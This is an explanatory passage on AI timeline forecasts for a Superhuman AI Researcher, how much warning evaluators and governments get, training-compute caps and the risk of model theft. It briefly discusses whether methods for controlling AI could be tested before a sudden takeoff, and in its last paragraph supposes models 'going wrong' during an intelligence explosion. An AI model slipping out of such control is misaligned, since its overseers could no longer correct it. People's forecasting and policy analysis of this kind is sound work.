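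Forecasts have changed considerably as the trend has changed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that assessment to calculate that AI assistance was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

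The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. (A company with this AI would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI.) Requiring the speedup to have been only 1.2x in May moved the date later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

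Filtering the simulations in this way assumes that the model is basically right and that one of its unlikely settings describes the real world. But a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also evidence that the model may be wrong. The forecasters looked for an error but could not reach strong conclusions. The measurement is uncertain too, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. The February date is therefore less reliable than the broader finding that several methods now point to 2027 or 2028.

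Other forecasters made smaller updates or still expect later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and says that many people should have updated months earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasters share the same record of steady improvement, but their dates differ by more than a decade because they disagree about how AI will affect the rate of improvement.

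### Warning time

Whether progress is smooth affects how early evaluators and governments need to act. Suppose they need nine months to test for a dangerous ability and put safeguards in place. If AI advances by one unit a year, they can wait until the ability is 0.75 units away. If the pace doubles at that point, they have only four and a half months, and a sudden jump of two units would leave them no time.

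Evaluators can prepare for a faster trend by starting evaluations earlier and watching how quickly AI speeds up research inside companies. A wider margin is less useful against rare large jumps, because it would have to be several units wide and would usually trigger safeguards years too early. Governments worried about such jumps need safeguards ready in advance and rapid access to unreleased models.

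Astral Codex Ten points out that a gradual takeoff would let researchers test systems slightly weaker than people and give governments time to respond. In a sudden takeoff, the methods for controlling AI would have to work without that practice. Yudkowsky doubts that warning would help much in either case. He cites the Covid pandemic, when governments saw the danger but kept regulators working slowly and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories.

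The effectiveness of limits on training compute also depends on where improvements come from. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs, but assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years could match one that uses 243 times as much compute today. Forethought argues that if most improvements depend on growing compute, the threefold estimate is too high and the cap would stay effective for longer. Trying to slow research on methods while letting training runs grow would work less well, because larger runs make new improvements easier to find.

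According to Patel, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He fears that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.
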